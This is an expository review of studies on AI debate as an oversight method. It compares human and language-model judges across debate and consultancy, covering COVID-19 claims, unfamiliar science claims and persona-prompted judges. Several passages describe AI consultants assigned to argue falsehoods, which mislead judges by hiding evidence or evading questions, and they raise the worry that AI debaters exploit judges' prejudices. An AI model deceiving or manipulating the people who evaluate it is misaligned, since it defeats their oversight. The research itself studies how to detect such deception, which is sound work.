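When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had quoted badly. The judges' own most common fault was inattention. In 25% of the wrong verdicts that Khan and colleagues examined, the judge had misread the debate or missed key evidence. In 4%, the judge's explanation favoured one answer but the judge clicked the other. Faulty logic accounted for 2% and misleading intuition for 5%.

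Inattention was less common in wrong consultancy verdicts, at 11%. Judges usually erred there because the dishonest consultant hid evidence, so they never saw it. Closer reading would therefore help people more in debate than in consultancy.

Michael and colleagues found much the same pattern with human debaters. Inattention contributed to 38% of wrong debate verdicts, and a dishonest debater who played to the judge's mistaken intuition contributed to 29%. In 25%, the judge had ended the debate after a single round, before either side could answer the other. The later experiment fixed the number of rounds at three partly to prevent this. In consultancy, hidden evidence was again the most common factor, contributing to 52% of wrong verdicts.

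Surface cues appear less often among these errors. Michael and colleagues attributed 13% of wrong debate verdicts (about three debates) to judges relying on superficial behaviour and 8% (about two) to rhetoric and style. People's inattention is real, but their biases are probably undercounted compared with models', because researchers gathered the evidence differently. They found the models' biases by changing one feature and watching the verdict, whereas they found people's errors by reading transcripts and the judges' own accounts. A judge swayed by length or position would be unlikely to have written that down. Khan and colleagues did compare people's accuracy across answer positions, but neither team padded one side's arguments to see how people would respond.

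### What persuades people and what persuades models

Khan and colleagues found that people judged about equally well whether the debaters were Claude 2.1 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, although model judges had ranked the two far apart. People and models may therefore be persuaded by different arguments.

That result is indirect, because people never saw the two models argue against each other. Each model debated a copy of itself, so the experiment showed that people could find the truth equally well in both models' debates, not that the two debaters would have won equally often. It had 32 questions, and its 519 judgements were split across two debaters and two procedures, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Model judges also disagreed with each other about how some debaters ranked. The result is therefore a weak hint, and it doesn't show what persuades human or model judges.

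The table gives the forum study's odds ratios for six features of a reply. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was associated with a changed mind.

| Feature of the reply | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Words not found in the original post | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Assertive words such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 (not significant) |
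| Bullet points or numbered lists | 1.06 (just short of significant) | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.90 |

People and models disagreed most clearly over novelty. People were more often persuaded by replies that brought in something new, while models favoured replies that stayed close to the wording of the post. They barely differed over formatting, although Chen and colleagues list it among the things that models favour. The two odds ratios are almost the same, and the models' is significant only because there were more model verdicts.

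They also sorted replies by the kind of appeal they made. Purely emotional replies changed 42% of posters' minds but persuaded the models only 24% of the time. Only about 60 replies, 1% of the total, were purely emotional, so the exact gap is uncertain. The models' weaker response to emotion is consistent with the tests on answer pairs, where Lukassen and colleagues found that an emotional rewrite of the better answer made current judges reject it. The typical typed decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. GPT-4-Turbo wrote those rewrites and may have made the answers less clear as well as more emotional. Some rewrites changed nearly every judge's verdict and others almost none. Without human verdicts on the same pairs, we can't tell whether people would have changed their verdicts too.

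In the forum study, the models' judgments agreed poorly with the posters'. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Half the replies had succeeded, so even GPT-5.5 matched the poster only about 59% of the time. This is less damning than Chen and colleagues suggest, because each model was trying to match the reaction of one particular stranger, and the study didn't measure how well another person would have done. The models agreed with each other much more than with the posters, but a group of human onlookers might have done the same.

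The wording of the task can also change whether a model judge is too easy or too hard to persuade. When the researchers told the models to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster, all eight became harder to persuade. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly accepted a reply in 37.6% of its verdicts and wrongly rejected one in 8.0% when playing the poster. When predicting the poster's reaction, it wrongly accepted a reply in 8.6% of its verdicts and wrongly rejected one in 38.2%.

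*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) does compare models with human judges. It took 631 opening debate speeches, each scored from 1 to 5 by 15 people, and had 23 models score them under similar instructions. The best models agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Larger models generally did better, though o3, one of the most advanced in the test, was among the weaker judges.

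The strong models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower marks, especially to speeches by older AI systems. Qwen-72B gave human speeches about 4, as people did, but gave speeches written by GPT-2 about 1.5, almost two points less than people gave them. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models are more decisive and exaggerate the difference between good and bad speeches. They also point out that averaging the marks of 15 people smooths out extremes. The harsher marks may do no harm in a debate where the judge only has to pick a winner, because that requires only the right order. But exaggerating the difference between the two sides would make a judge overconfident.

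In the same paper, five of the best model judges rated new speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters. No people rated the new speeches, so the result could mean that the speeches were better or that the models share a taste for them.

*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 Oxford-style debates between Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced debaters. Each debate had six turns, and five people rated it without knowing who had argued. They generally rated the model higher on presentation, such as clarity, confidence and formality, but scored the two sides about equal on most points of substance, including evidence and originality. The model won 51.2% of the time.

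The debater with equal substance and better presentation won only half of the debates. This suggests that people gave presentation little weight when they chose a winner, although 100 debates are too few to rule out an advantage of several points. The raters' own opinions also tended to move towards the side they had picked, whether a person or the model had argued it. These motions had no correct answer, so the study can't show whether the raters were moving towards the truth.

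## Contested health claims: people, plain models and models given a persona

The people who judged debates about science fiction stories had no reason to prefer one answer, but people already have views on many important questions before they hear any argument. Rahman and colleagues chose claims about COVID-19 for this reason. Their judges were people, plain language models, and models instructed to play those same people, and they ran both debates and consultancies with each group. After debate, the plain models were about as accurate as people, and the models with a persona were more accurate. However, neither kind of model matched people's individual verdicts much more often than accuracy alone would predict.

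### Claims, sources and judges

The claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o rejected those whose wording gave away the answer or whose truth depended on the date, and the researchers then picked 121 by hand. Two examples are the claims that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones and that hydroxychloroquine consistently improves the outlook for hospital patients. The judge had to decide whether each claim was true or false.

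GPT-4o also played the debaters and the consultant. The researchers searched the web for pages on both sides of each claim and gave GPT-4o extracts to cite, while judges had to rely on the arguments. Reliable pages were easy to find, but finding misinformation often took targeted searches, so the honest side probably had better material. Each session had three rounds, and the judge could ask questions in each. Human judges gave an unaided verdict and a confidence rating before each session, then gave both again at the end.

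Half of the 68 people held mainstream views about the pandemic. The other half were sceptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. Participants already held these beliefs, whereas Carro and colleagues induced beliefs in their experiment. Before hearing any argument, the two groups were similarly accurate, with mainstream participants right about 64% of the time and sceptics about 61%. Many of the claims concern details that a general outlook doesn't settle, such as whether men develop more antibodies than women, so many participants with strong views about the pandemic may have had no strong view on the claim they were judging.

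All 68 people judged consultancies. The researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This selection and the judges' earlier practice may account for some of debate's apparent benefit.

These details come from the June 2025 preprint. In the final version, presented at NeurIPS, Rahman and colleagues add human verdicts on climate claims and report that debate beat consultancy by 4% to 10% across the two topics. Debate's advantage was 10 points on COVID-19 claims, so it was presumably about 4 on climate claims. The main accuracy figures for COVID-19 are the same in both versions.

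### Debate cost people fewer right answers

The third and fourth rows of this table are calculated from percentages in the paper.

| People judging COVID-19 claims | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the session | 63.2% | 61.4% |
| Accuracy after the session | 70.1% | 60.0% |
| Wrong opening answers that people corrected | 45% | 46% |
| Right opening answers that people abandoned | 15% | 31% |
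| Brier score before the session | 0.272 | 0.266 |
| Brier score after the session | 0.231 | 0.335 |

There were 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy. The benefit of debate was 10 points over consultancy and 7 points over the unaided answer. Because the debate judges started almost 2 points ahead, comparing the changes is fairer. Debate judges gained 6.9 points and consultancy judges lost 1.4, which puts the benefit over consultancy nearer 8 points. This doesn't fully correct for differences between the judges, since people chosen for good reasoning may also be better at weighing arguments, which their opening answers wouldn't show.

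People corrected about the same share of their mistakes in debate and consultancy. Debate did better because people abandoned half as many right answers. The difference was largest among people who started with the right answer but were less than 40% confident in it. Of these, 41% abandoned it after a consultancy, compared with 12% after a debate.

The reported figures imply that people sided with the consultant in 73% of consultancy sessions. They were right 84% of the time when it argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. Rahman and colleagues' figures show that people switched to the consultant's side in 60% of the sessions where it disagreed with them, although the paper says such consultants often met resistance.

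One session concerned a true claim, that air conditioning had carried droplets containing the coronavirus. The judge, a sceptic, began 75% confident that it was true. The consultant had to argue that it was false. It mentioned a restaurant outbreak in Guangzhou but blamed the direction of the airflow instead of the air conditioning. The judge asked whether air conditioners recirculate air that might contain the virus. The consultant agreed that they recirculate air but said this didn't prove they spread infectious droplets, then returned to the importance of ventilation. The judge finished 100% confident that the claim was false. An opponent could have pointed out that the air conditioning was producing the airflow.

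Mainstream participants trusted consultants more than sceptics did. When the consultant was wrong, they sided with it 71% of the time, compared with 53% for sceptics. After consultancy, mainstream participants' accuracy fell from 63% to 56%, while sceptics' accuracy rose from 59% to 64%. Debate raised both groups' accuracy by 7 points. The researchers say debate helped mainstream participants more, with a benefit over consultancy of 15 points, compared with 5 for sceptics. Since debate helped both groups equally, nearly all of that difference comes from how they responded to consultants. The difference may be due to chance, because a direct test of whether the benefit depended on belief was not significant (p = 0.13).

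After consultancy, people's Brier score was 0.335, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%. Their opening verdicts also scored worse than 0.25. The rating scale may partly explain this, because it ran from 0 to 100 for a choice between two answers. A person who was guessing should have entered 50, but might reasonably have thought that no confidence meant 0. One judge called a claim true with 20% confidence, which taken literally means the claim was probably false.

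Everyone used the same scale, so the comparison between debate and consultancy is more reliable than the scores themselves. Accuracy explains only a small part of the gap between the two scores. Judges whose stated confidence always equalled their true accuracy would score 0.21 if they were right 70% of the time and 0.24 if they were right 60% of the time, a difference of 0.03, while the observed difference was 0.10. The rest must come from how well people's confidence matched whether they were right. For example, mainstream participants who began wrong and stayed wrong became 20 points more confident after a consultancy and 10 points more confident after a debate.

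### How accurate the model judges were

Rahman and colleagues tested two plain model judges, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. They also gave GPT-4o a persona prompt based on each human participant. In one version only the judge saw the persona, and in the other the debaters and consultants saw it too.

| Judge | After consultancy | After debate | Benefit of debate over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
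| People | 60.0% | 70.1% | 10.1 points |
| Plain Qwen2.5-7B | 51.7% | 70.7% | 19.0 points |
| Plain GPT-4o | 50.8% to 69.8% | 69.8% | under 19 points |
| GPT-4o with a private persona | 58.3% to 77.3% | 77.3% | under 19 points |
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 59.5% to 78.5% | 78.5% | under 19 points |

The ranges follow from the paper's statements that every judge did better after debate than after consultancy and that Qwen had the largest gap. The ranges are wide, but they rule out a benefit for GPT-4o as large as Qwen's.

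As a stand-in for human judges, Qwen would have predicted their accuracy after debate to within a percentage point, but it would have overestimated the benefit of debate over consultancy by nearly a factor of two. GPT-4-Turbo overestimated this benefit by a similar amount in the reading comprehension experiment. In both experiments, the model's accuracy after consultancy was close to chance, while people did better. A judge who agreed with every consultant would score 50%, so Qwen may have agreed with consultants more often than people did, although its accuracy alone can't show that.

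The plain GPT-4o judge was the same model as the debaters, so it was as capable as they were, though it lacked their web extracts. It had also probably read a lot about COVID-19 in training. Prior knowledge may therefore account for more of its 69.8% accuracy than of people's 70.1%. In a further analysis, the researchers mention that Qwen sometimes improved on its unaided answers after a debate, which implies that at other times it didn't. People improved by 7 points on average. The debates may therefore have helped people but done little for the models, even though both were about equally accurate afterward.

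### Why the persona judges did better than the people they played

Each persona prompt had the model judge as one participant. It listed that person's age, gender, politics, income, ethnicity, education, religion and a few other details, followed by their yes-or-no answers to thirteen questions about COVID-19.

Giving GPT-4o personas based on the participants raised its accuracy by 8 or 9 points. This is odd, because half the participants were sceptics, and imitating someone who doubts that vaccines work isn't an obvious way to judge COVID-19 claims better. Both persona versions were also significantly more accurate than the people they were supposed to imitate.

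The persona prompts also included rules about evidence, which seem a likelier explanation. A citation counted as verified only if it gave both a brief key point and a web address. The judge had to challenge claims without proper citations and take note of them before reaching a verdict. The plain prompt asked the judge to consider how well the debaters used their sources, but it had no such rules. Stricter checking could easily make a judge more accurate with or without a persona. The study did not test this separately, because none of its judges had the evidence rules without a persona.

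Telling the debaters about the judge's persona made little difference. They were instructed to use it to their advantage, but accuracy was 1.2 points higher than when the persona was private, which is well within sampling error. One worry about AI debaters is that they will play on a judge's prejudices. This result doesn't show whether that would work on people, because only models judged the tailored debates. A person may respond quite differently to an argument written for someone of their age, faith and politics than a model does when playing that person.

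The published transcripts suggest that the model didn't question consultants the way the human judges did. In one consultancy, a GPT-4o judge with a sceptic's persona assessed the false claim that an early COVID-19 vaccine had produced little increase in neutralising antibodies. The consultant argued that the claim was true, calling antibody levels 1.9 to 4.6 times those of recovered patients modest. The judge asked how this compared with what researchers normally expect at this stage of testing, and then asked for benchmarks from other vaccines. These are better questions than most people would think of, and they sound more like a journal reviewer's than a member of the public's.

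The judge still made a mistake. The consultant cited a related vaccine as an example of a stronger response, with levels 3.8 times those of recovered patients. That figure lies inside the range it was supposed to exceed. The judge missed this and accepted the claim. One transcript can't establish a pattern, but this model erred differently from the person who was persuaded about air conditioning. That person accepted an evasive answer to a simple question, while the model asked for exactly the right comparison and then failed to check the numbers.

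For someone who wants an automated judge of health claims, the persona models' 78.5% accuracy is better than the human participants' 70.1%, and the cause of the improvement matters less. Rahman and colleagues had that use in mind when they suggested that persona judges could help supervise advanced models. If the model is meant to stand in for people, however, the extra accuracy is an error, because a model that imitated these participants perfectly would have made the same mistakes and scored 70.1%.

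### Agreement on individual verdicts

The researchers also measured how often GPT-4o reached the same verdict as a person on the same claim.

| GPT-4o judge | All participants | Mainstream | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy, plain | 52.2% | 53.7% | 50.7% |
| Consultancy, with persona | 64.7% | 67.4% | 62.0% |
| Debate, plain | 67.9% | 65.5% | 70.4% |
| Debate, with persona | 66.1% | 67.2% | 64.8% |

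The researchers ran a new session on the same claim for the model instead of showing it the person's transcript. The model asked its own questions and got replies to them. The person's and the model's verdicts could therefore differ either because they weighed the arguments differently or because they saw different arguments.

Rahman and colleagues compared each agreement rate with 50% and found that all were significantly higher except those for the plain judge in consultancy. But 50% is too low a baseline for judges who are usually right.

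The published accuracies allow a rough correction, which is not in the paper. After debate, people were right 70.1% of the time and plain GPT-4o 69.8%. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree whenever both were right or both were wrong:

0.701 × 0.698 + 0.299 × 0.302 = 0.489 + 0.090 ≈ 0.58

So they should agree about 58% of the time without sharing any tendency to err on the same claims. They agreed 67.9% of the time, about 10 points more. Dividing that excess by the largest possible excess gives a corrected agreement:

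(0.679 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.24

A score of 0 would mean that they agreed exactly as often as their accuracies predict, and 1 would mean that they always agreed.

By the same reasoning, a persona judge with 78.5% accuracy should agree with people about 61% of the time. The actual rate was 66.1%, which gives a corrected agreement of about 0.12, or 0.13 using the private persona's accuracy. The persona prompt made GPT-4o more accurate but, if anything, worse at predicting what a particular person would decide.

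A judge that was never wrong would agree with these participants 70.1% of the time, because that is how often they were right. No GPT-4o judge agreed with them that often. Yet this judge would be useless for finding out which false arguments people fall for, since it would never fall for any. An experimenter therefore can't tell from raw agreement whether a model judges like people or is just often right.

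### How far to trust the correction

The calculation assumes that the accuracy and agreement figures describe the same set of verdicts. It also uses a different baseline from Cohen's kappa, the measure in the forum study of Chen and colleagues. Kappa's baseline depends on how often each judge answers "true" or "false", regardless of who is right. The researchers balanced true and false claims. If the judges also gave both verdicts equally often, the baseline would be 50% and kappa would be about 0.36 for the plain judge and 0.32 for the persona judge, which means more agreement than from tossing coins. The calculation's lower figures are more relevant to whether a model can stand in for a human judge, because they remove the agreement that comes from both judges being fairly accurate.

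Even the lower figures may be too high, because the calculation assumes that every claim is equally hard. Suppose that people and the model are each right 90% of the time on half the claims and 50% of the time on the rest, so both are 70% accurate overall. If their mistakes are unrelated within each half, they will agree on 82% of the easier claims and 50% of the harder ones, or 66% overall, which is close to the 67.9% observed. Most of the plain judge's corrected agreement could therefore come from people and the model finding the same claims hard. That would still help predict which claims people will struggle with, but it doesn't show that the same arguments persuaded people and the model.

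Sampling error also limits the comparison. With 448 pairs of verdicts, it is at least 4 points either way for each agreement rate and about 0.1 for the corrected figures. The plain judge's 0.24 is therefore fairly clearly above zero, while the persona judge's 0.12 is only just above it. Accuracy was 8 points higher with the persona and agreement did not visibly improve, but the data can't establish that agreement got worse.

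The most useful comparison would be how often two people agreed after debating the same claim. The researchers could calculate this because, with 448 debate sessions on at most 121 claims, many claims must have had several human judges. If two people agreed about 68% of the time, plain GPT-4o predicts a person's verdict about as well as another person would. If they agreed 80% of the time, the model misses a good deal of what people's judgments have in common.

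### Where personas did help

In consultancy, GPT-4o agreed with people clearly more often when given a persona. Plain GPT-4o matched people 52.2% of the time. Its accuracy was between 50.8% and 69.8%, so it would have matched them 50% to 54% of the time if its mistakes were unrelated to theirs. Its agreement corrected for this was close to zero across that range. With a persona, it matched people 64.7% of the time, and the same calculation gives a corrected agreement of 0.20 to 0.27.

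One reason may be that the prompts revealed a lot about the people. The researchers matched claims to the questions in their opening survey, so someone who had answered a question about hydroxychloroquine was likely to judge a claim about that drug. The persona included that answer. When the model had only a consultant's argument, it may have relied on the answer. In a debate it had more evidence to weigh, and the answer may have mattered less.

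This doesn't fit people's behaviour very well, though. They changed their opening verdict in 37% of consultancies and 26% of debates, so their prior views predicted their final verdicts less well in consultancy, where personas helped most.

The persona prompt may also have raised GPT-4o's agreement with people by making it more inclined to believe the consultant. Two judges who each side with the same consultant 73% of the time, as people did, will agree on about 61% of claims even if they have nothing else in common. By the same arithmetic, the plain judge's 52.2% agreement would fit a model that sided with the consultant only about 55% of the time. That seems low, because the researchers found that wrong consultants sharply reduced plain GPT-4o's accuracy. The new consultants may not always have argued for the same side as the person's consultant. Knowing how often each model judge sided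 with its consultant, and whether the assigned sides matched, would help to settle this.

In debate, personas raised agreement with mainstream participants by 1.7 points and lowered it with sceptics by 5.6. This was unexpected, because a plain model presumably starts out closer to the mainstream, so a prompt that captured how sceptics think should have helped most with sceptics. Both changes are small, and with a little over 200 sessions in each group, either could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues conclude that debate reflects the variety of human judgement without personas, while consultancy needs them. A simpler reading is that most of the agreement after debate arises because people and GPT-4o were both right about 70% of the time.

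## Unfamiliar science and technology claims: debate helped people but not most models

Prior knowledge had made it hard to isolate the effect of debate in the COVID-19 results, so Carro and colleagues chose less familiar subjects and asked every judge for an answer before and after the debate. They concluded that debate corrects people's judgements but not those of weaker models. Debate did help people, though probably by less than the main figure suggests. The conclusion about models is less certain, because most of them started with far more right answers than people and had less room to improve.

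### Claims and starting beliefs

The researchers picked ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life, exascale computing and nuclear fusion. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false in every pair. No outside experts checked the 100 pairs.

Carro and colleagues also call judges with the right general belief about a topic "grounded" and those with the wrong one "erroneous". For supersonic aircraft, the right belief is that people have built them, and the wrong one is that nobody has built one that can reliably reach the speed of sound.

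The general belief affects which specific statements sound plausible. In one pair about US policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that it paid for exploratory research and then decided that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed is more likely to choose the false statement. But people's general belief matched their specific answer only 67% of the time, so a grounded judge could easily start with the wrong answer.

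Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. Neither had access to a text that the judge couldn't see. Each debater had to stay consistent with the general belief behind its statement, even if that belief was false. In the supersonic debate, one debater pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976 and that US regulators had prohibited civil supersonic flight in 1973. The other denied that anyone had achieved reliable supersonic flight and argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who remembers Concorde can settle this at once, but any other judge has to decide which debater is making things up.

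The researchers recruited the human judges online, told them not to look anything up and gave each a single session. They analysed answers from 507 people in five conditions: a consultancy, a debate followed by the same question, a debate followed by a different question on the same topic, and two in which people discussed the debate with others before giving a final answer. Eight models also served as judges: five commercial ones (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and three small open ones (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B). Each model judged nearly every debate twice, with the order of the arguments reversed the second time.

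### What debate and consultancy did to people's answers

This table covers the people who answered the same question before and after their session. The third and fourth rows are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 41.3% | 51.25% |
| Accuracy after | 57.6% | 48.75% |
| Wrong answers that people corrected | 35% | 41% |
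| Right answers that people abandoned | 11% | 44% |
| Mean confidence before | 58% | 57% |
| Mean confidence after | 68% | 73% |

Debate raised accuracy by 16 points, a gain that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). Accuracy fell slightly after consultancy, but the drop could easily be due to chance.

As in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 study, people corrected their mistakes about as often in consultancy as in debate, but fewer gave up right answers after a debate. Of those who started with the right answer, 4 of 38 gave it up after a debate, compared with 18 of 41 after a consultancy. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large (p ≈ 0.001), although this comparison was chosen after seeing the results. Consultancy also raised people's confidence more than debate did, without making them more accurate.

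Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the debate about US policy, for example, the new question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. These people scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered before the debate. Carro and colleagues note that this is close to the 57.6% scored by people who answered the original question again, and suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two scores runs from −15 to +13 points, and 58.4% isn't significantly better than guessing, so the result is also compatible with no carry-over.

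### The debate group's low start

The debate group started with 54 wrong answers and 38 right ones, and a quarter of the group changed their answer. If they had changed at random, they would still have fixed more mistakes than they made, and accuracy would have risen by about 4 points. The other 12 points of the 16-point gain arose because people were much more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.008).

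The consultancy group had started 10 points higher, so final accuracy was only 9 points higher after debate than after consultancy. Carro and colleagues don't report a direct test of this difference, but Fisher's exact test on their counts (53 of 92 people right after debate, 39 of 80 after consultancy) gives p ≈ 0.29. The benefit of debate over consultancy could plausibly be anywhere from −6 to +24 points. If we compare gains instead of final accuracies, debate's advantage is 19 points with p ≈ 0.03, but that would not be significant after the correction the researchers applied to their other tests.

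The two groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to debate. The researchers report assigning people to subtopics at random, but don't say whether they did the same for conditions. They paid the debate judges about £17 an hour on average and the consultancy judges about £11.50, and better-paid judges may have read more carefully.

The 232 people in the two discussion conditions also read a debate alone and answered again before talking to anyone. When they are combined with the original 92, accuracy across all 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Fifty-eight people corrected a wrong answer and 25 abandoned a right one (p < 0.001). Because this larger group started close to 50%, random answer changes can't account for much of its gain.

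Debate therefore seems to improve on the unaided answer, but by closer to 10 points than 16. The evidence that debate beats consultancy is no stronger than before, because the consultancy condition still has only 80 people. The larger debate group's gain was 13 points better than the consultancy group's (p ≈ 0.10).

### Models that already knew most of the answers

Before any debate, all eight models were far more accurate than people. The small models scored between 68% and 74%, and the commercial ones between 85% and 93%. These scores were all higher than people's accuracy after a debate.

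The table shows the commercial models when they had no instructions about what to believe. The last two columns follow from the published percentages.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 43% | 1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 43% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 63% | 6% |
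| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 30% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 18% | 10% |

GPT-5.2's gain was the only significant change among these models (p = 0.044), and the test may overstate its significance because it treated the two orders of each debate as separate evidence. Claude Sonnet 4's fall was not significant (p = 0.068). All three small models also got worse, but only Gemma's fall, from 72.3% to 47.5%, was significant. Llama fell from 74.4% to 62.8% and Qwen from 68.2% to 58.6%.

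Carro and colleagues do not report a test of whether people gained more than models. By a rough calculation from their figures, the 92 people gained 11 points more than GPT-5.2 (p ≈ 0.04) and 23 points more than Claude Sonnet 4 (p < 0.001). With all 324 people included, the difference from GPT-5.2 shrinks to 5 points and could easily be due to chance.

Percentage points are an unfair measure here because GPT-5.2 had only 15 points to gain and couldn't have matched the 92 people's improvement even by getting every question right. Debate reduced GPT-5.2's errors by a net 37%, compared with 28% for the people.

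Whether debate helps or harms can depend on starting accuracy. Suppose 100 people began with 85 right answers and changed their minds at the rates in the first row of the table. They would correct about 5 of their 15 mistakes but abandon about 9 of their right answers, finishing at 81%. At those rates, debate helps only groups that start below about 77%. This isn't a forecast, because people who really knew 85% of the answers would presumably keep more of them. But a judge that starts with high accuracy could lose some of it even if it handled debates as well as these people did. Claude Sonnet 4 lost accuracy, but it handled debates somewhat worse than they did, correcting a smaller share of its mistakes.

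Prior knowledge explains why some models gained little from debate much better than it explains why others lost a lot. Gemma lost 25 points, and it would have lost none by ignoring the debate and repeating its first answer. Much of the small models' difficulty came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. An experimenter who always put the true side first would have concluded that debate helps Llama. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear order effect in the runs where the researchers tested for one, so position bias probably doesn't explain its drop.

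Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that judged both debates and consultancies. It scored 78.9% after debate and 76.6% after consultancy, which wasn't a significant difference. The difference for people was 9 points, which wasn't significant either. The study therefore can't show that choosing debate over consultancy matters more for people than for this model.

### Models told what to believe

To bring the models down to people's starting level, Carro and colleagues assigned them beliefs. The instructions gave the model the right general belief about the topic half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Most of the models then started at about 50% accuracy on average. The figures below show accuracy before and after debate, rounded to whole numbers.

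| Judge | Grounded | Erroneous | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62% → 70% | 20% → 44% | 41% → 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% → 100% | 4% → 20% | 50% → 60% |
| GPT-4o | 90% → 95% | 18% → 27% | 54% → 61% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% → 100% | 6% → 8% | 53% → 54% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% → 99% | 17% → 6% | 52% → 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% → 93% | 13% → 8% | 52% → 51% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% → 70% | 25% → 33% | 53% → 51% |
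| Gemma-3-4B | 77% → 62% | 11% → 18% | 44% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82% → 74% | 45% → 14% | 63% → 44% |

With prior knowledge suppressed in this way, two of the five commercial models gained significantly, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10 points and GPT-4o by 7. Neither had gained when it started with high accuracy. This supports the view that prior knowledge had obscured some of the benefit of debate, and it suggests that the summary "weaker AI models do not" is too sweeping.

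GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 moved towards whatever belief they had been given. Debate made their grounded versions more accurate and their erroneous versions less accurate, and the two changes almost cancelled out. GPT-5.2's grounded version gained 13 points and its erroneous version lost 11, so its overall accuracy changed by only 1 point.

The instructions may have caused some of this. They told the model to "respond authentically from this perspective throughout all interactions". The question after the debate included the model's earlier answer and told it to take that belief into account, disregard its general knowledge, and change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. Carro and colleagues accept that these instructions may conflict, and that part of the result may reflect how a model handles the conflict rather than how it weighs the arguments.

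The question before the debate didn't repeat any of this. A model might therefore have moved towards its assigned belief because the second question put more emphasis on that belief, regardless of what the debaters wrote. Asking the second question without a debate would have measured that effect, but the researchers report no such control. The ban on general knowledge also left a model with nothing to check the debaters' claims against. The published procedure describes no similar rule for people.

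In consultancy, Claude Sonnet 4 moved the other way. Its grounded version fell from 92% to 75% and its erroneous version rose from 11% to 21%, as if it deferred to whichever consultant it was given. This may have been easier because the final question referred to the assigned belief but didn't show the earlier answer.

Conflicting instructions can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma's accuracy fell sharply even when it was assigned no belief, and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved under the same instructions that GPT-5.2 received.

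For the small models, the researchers tried stronger ways of creating a belief. They added demographic details to the prompt, or adjusted the model's internal activations to resemble those of a suitable character. One character meant to hold wrong beliefs was a sceptic with a lifelong fear of flying. Combining every method made the models' answers fit the intended belief 79% of the time, but debate didn't significantly improve any small model under any method. The small models lost 8 to 11 points on average.

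None of this shows that a model believes what its instructions tell it to. Several of the same researchers noted in an earlier study without human judges, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), that there is no agreed way to measure a model's prior beliefs, and they called their own method relatively weak. In the present study, the assigned beliefs had a stronger effect than people's real ones, matching the model's specific answer 87% of the time, compared with 67% for people.

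The average accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro with assigned beliefs rose from 50% to 60%, almost the same change as for the 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. But among judges who started out wrong about the topic, 44% of the people in the main debate group had the right answer after debate, while 20% of Gemini's verdicts were right. Using Gemini as a stand-in for people would therefore lead researchers to greatly underestimate how much debate can help those who start out mistaken.

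### A gap of the wrong size

Carro and colleagues also suggest that Claude Sonnet 4 was too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to benefit from its debate arguments, and that the small models were too weak to evaluate them.

Earlier results loosely fit this idea. Kenton and colleagues had Gemini Pro 1.5 debate text questions without an information gap. GPT-3.5 judged better after debate than unaided (p = 0.037), while Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse after debate, and so did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged debates between copies of itself.

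The new results don't fit this pattern well. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are the most recent of the commercial judges and presumably among the closest to the debater, yet they were the only two that improved without assigned beliefs. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal also report a large gain for a judge from a neighbouring generation in *When does debate help a weak judge?*. Claude Opus 4.5 judged Claude Opus 4.6's solutions to logic puzzles 11 points more accurately when a critic commented on them than when Opus 4.6 alone explained its answer.

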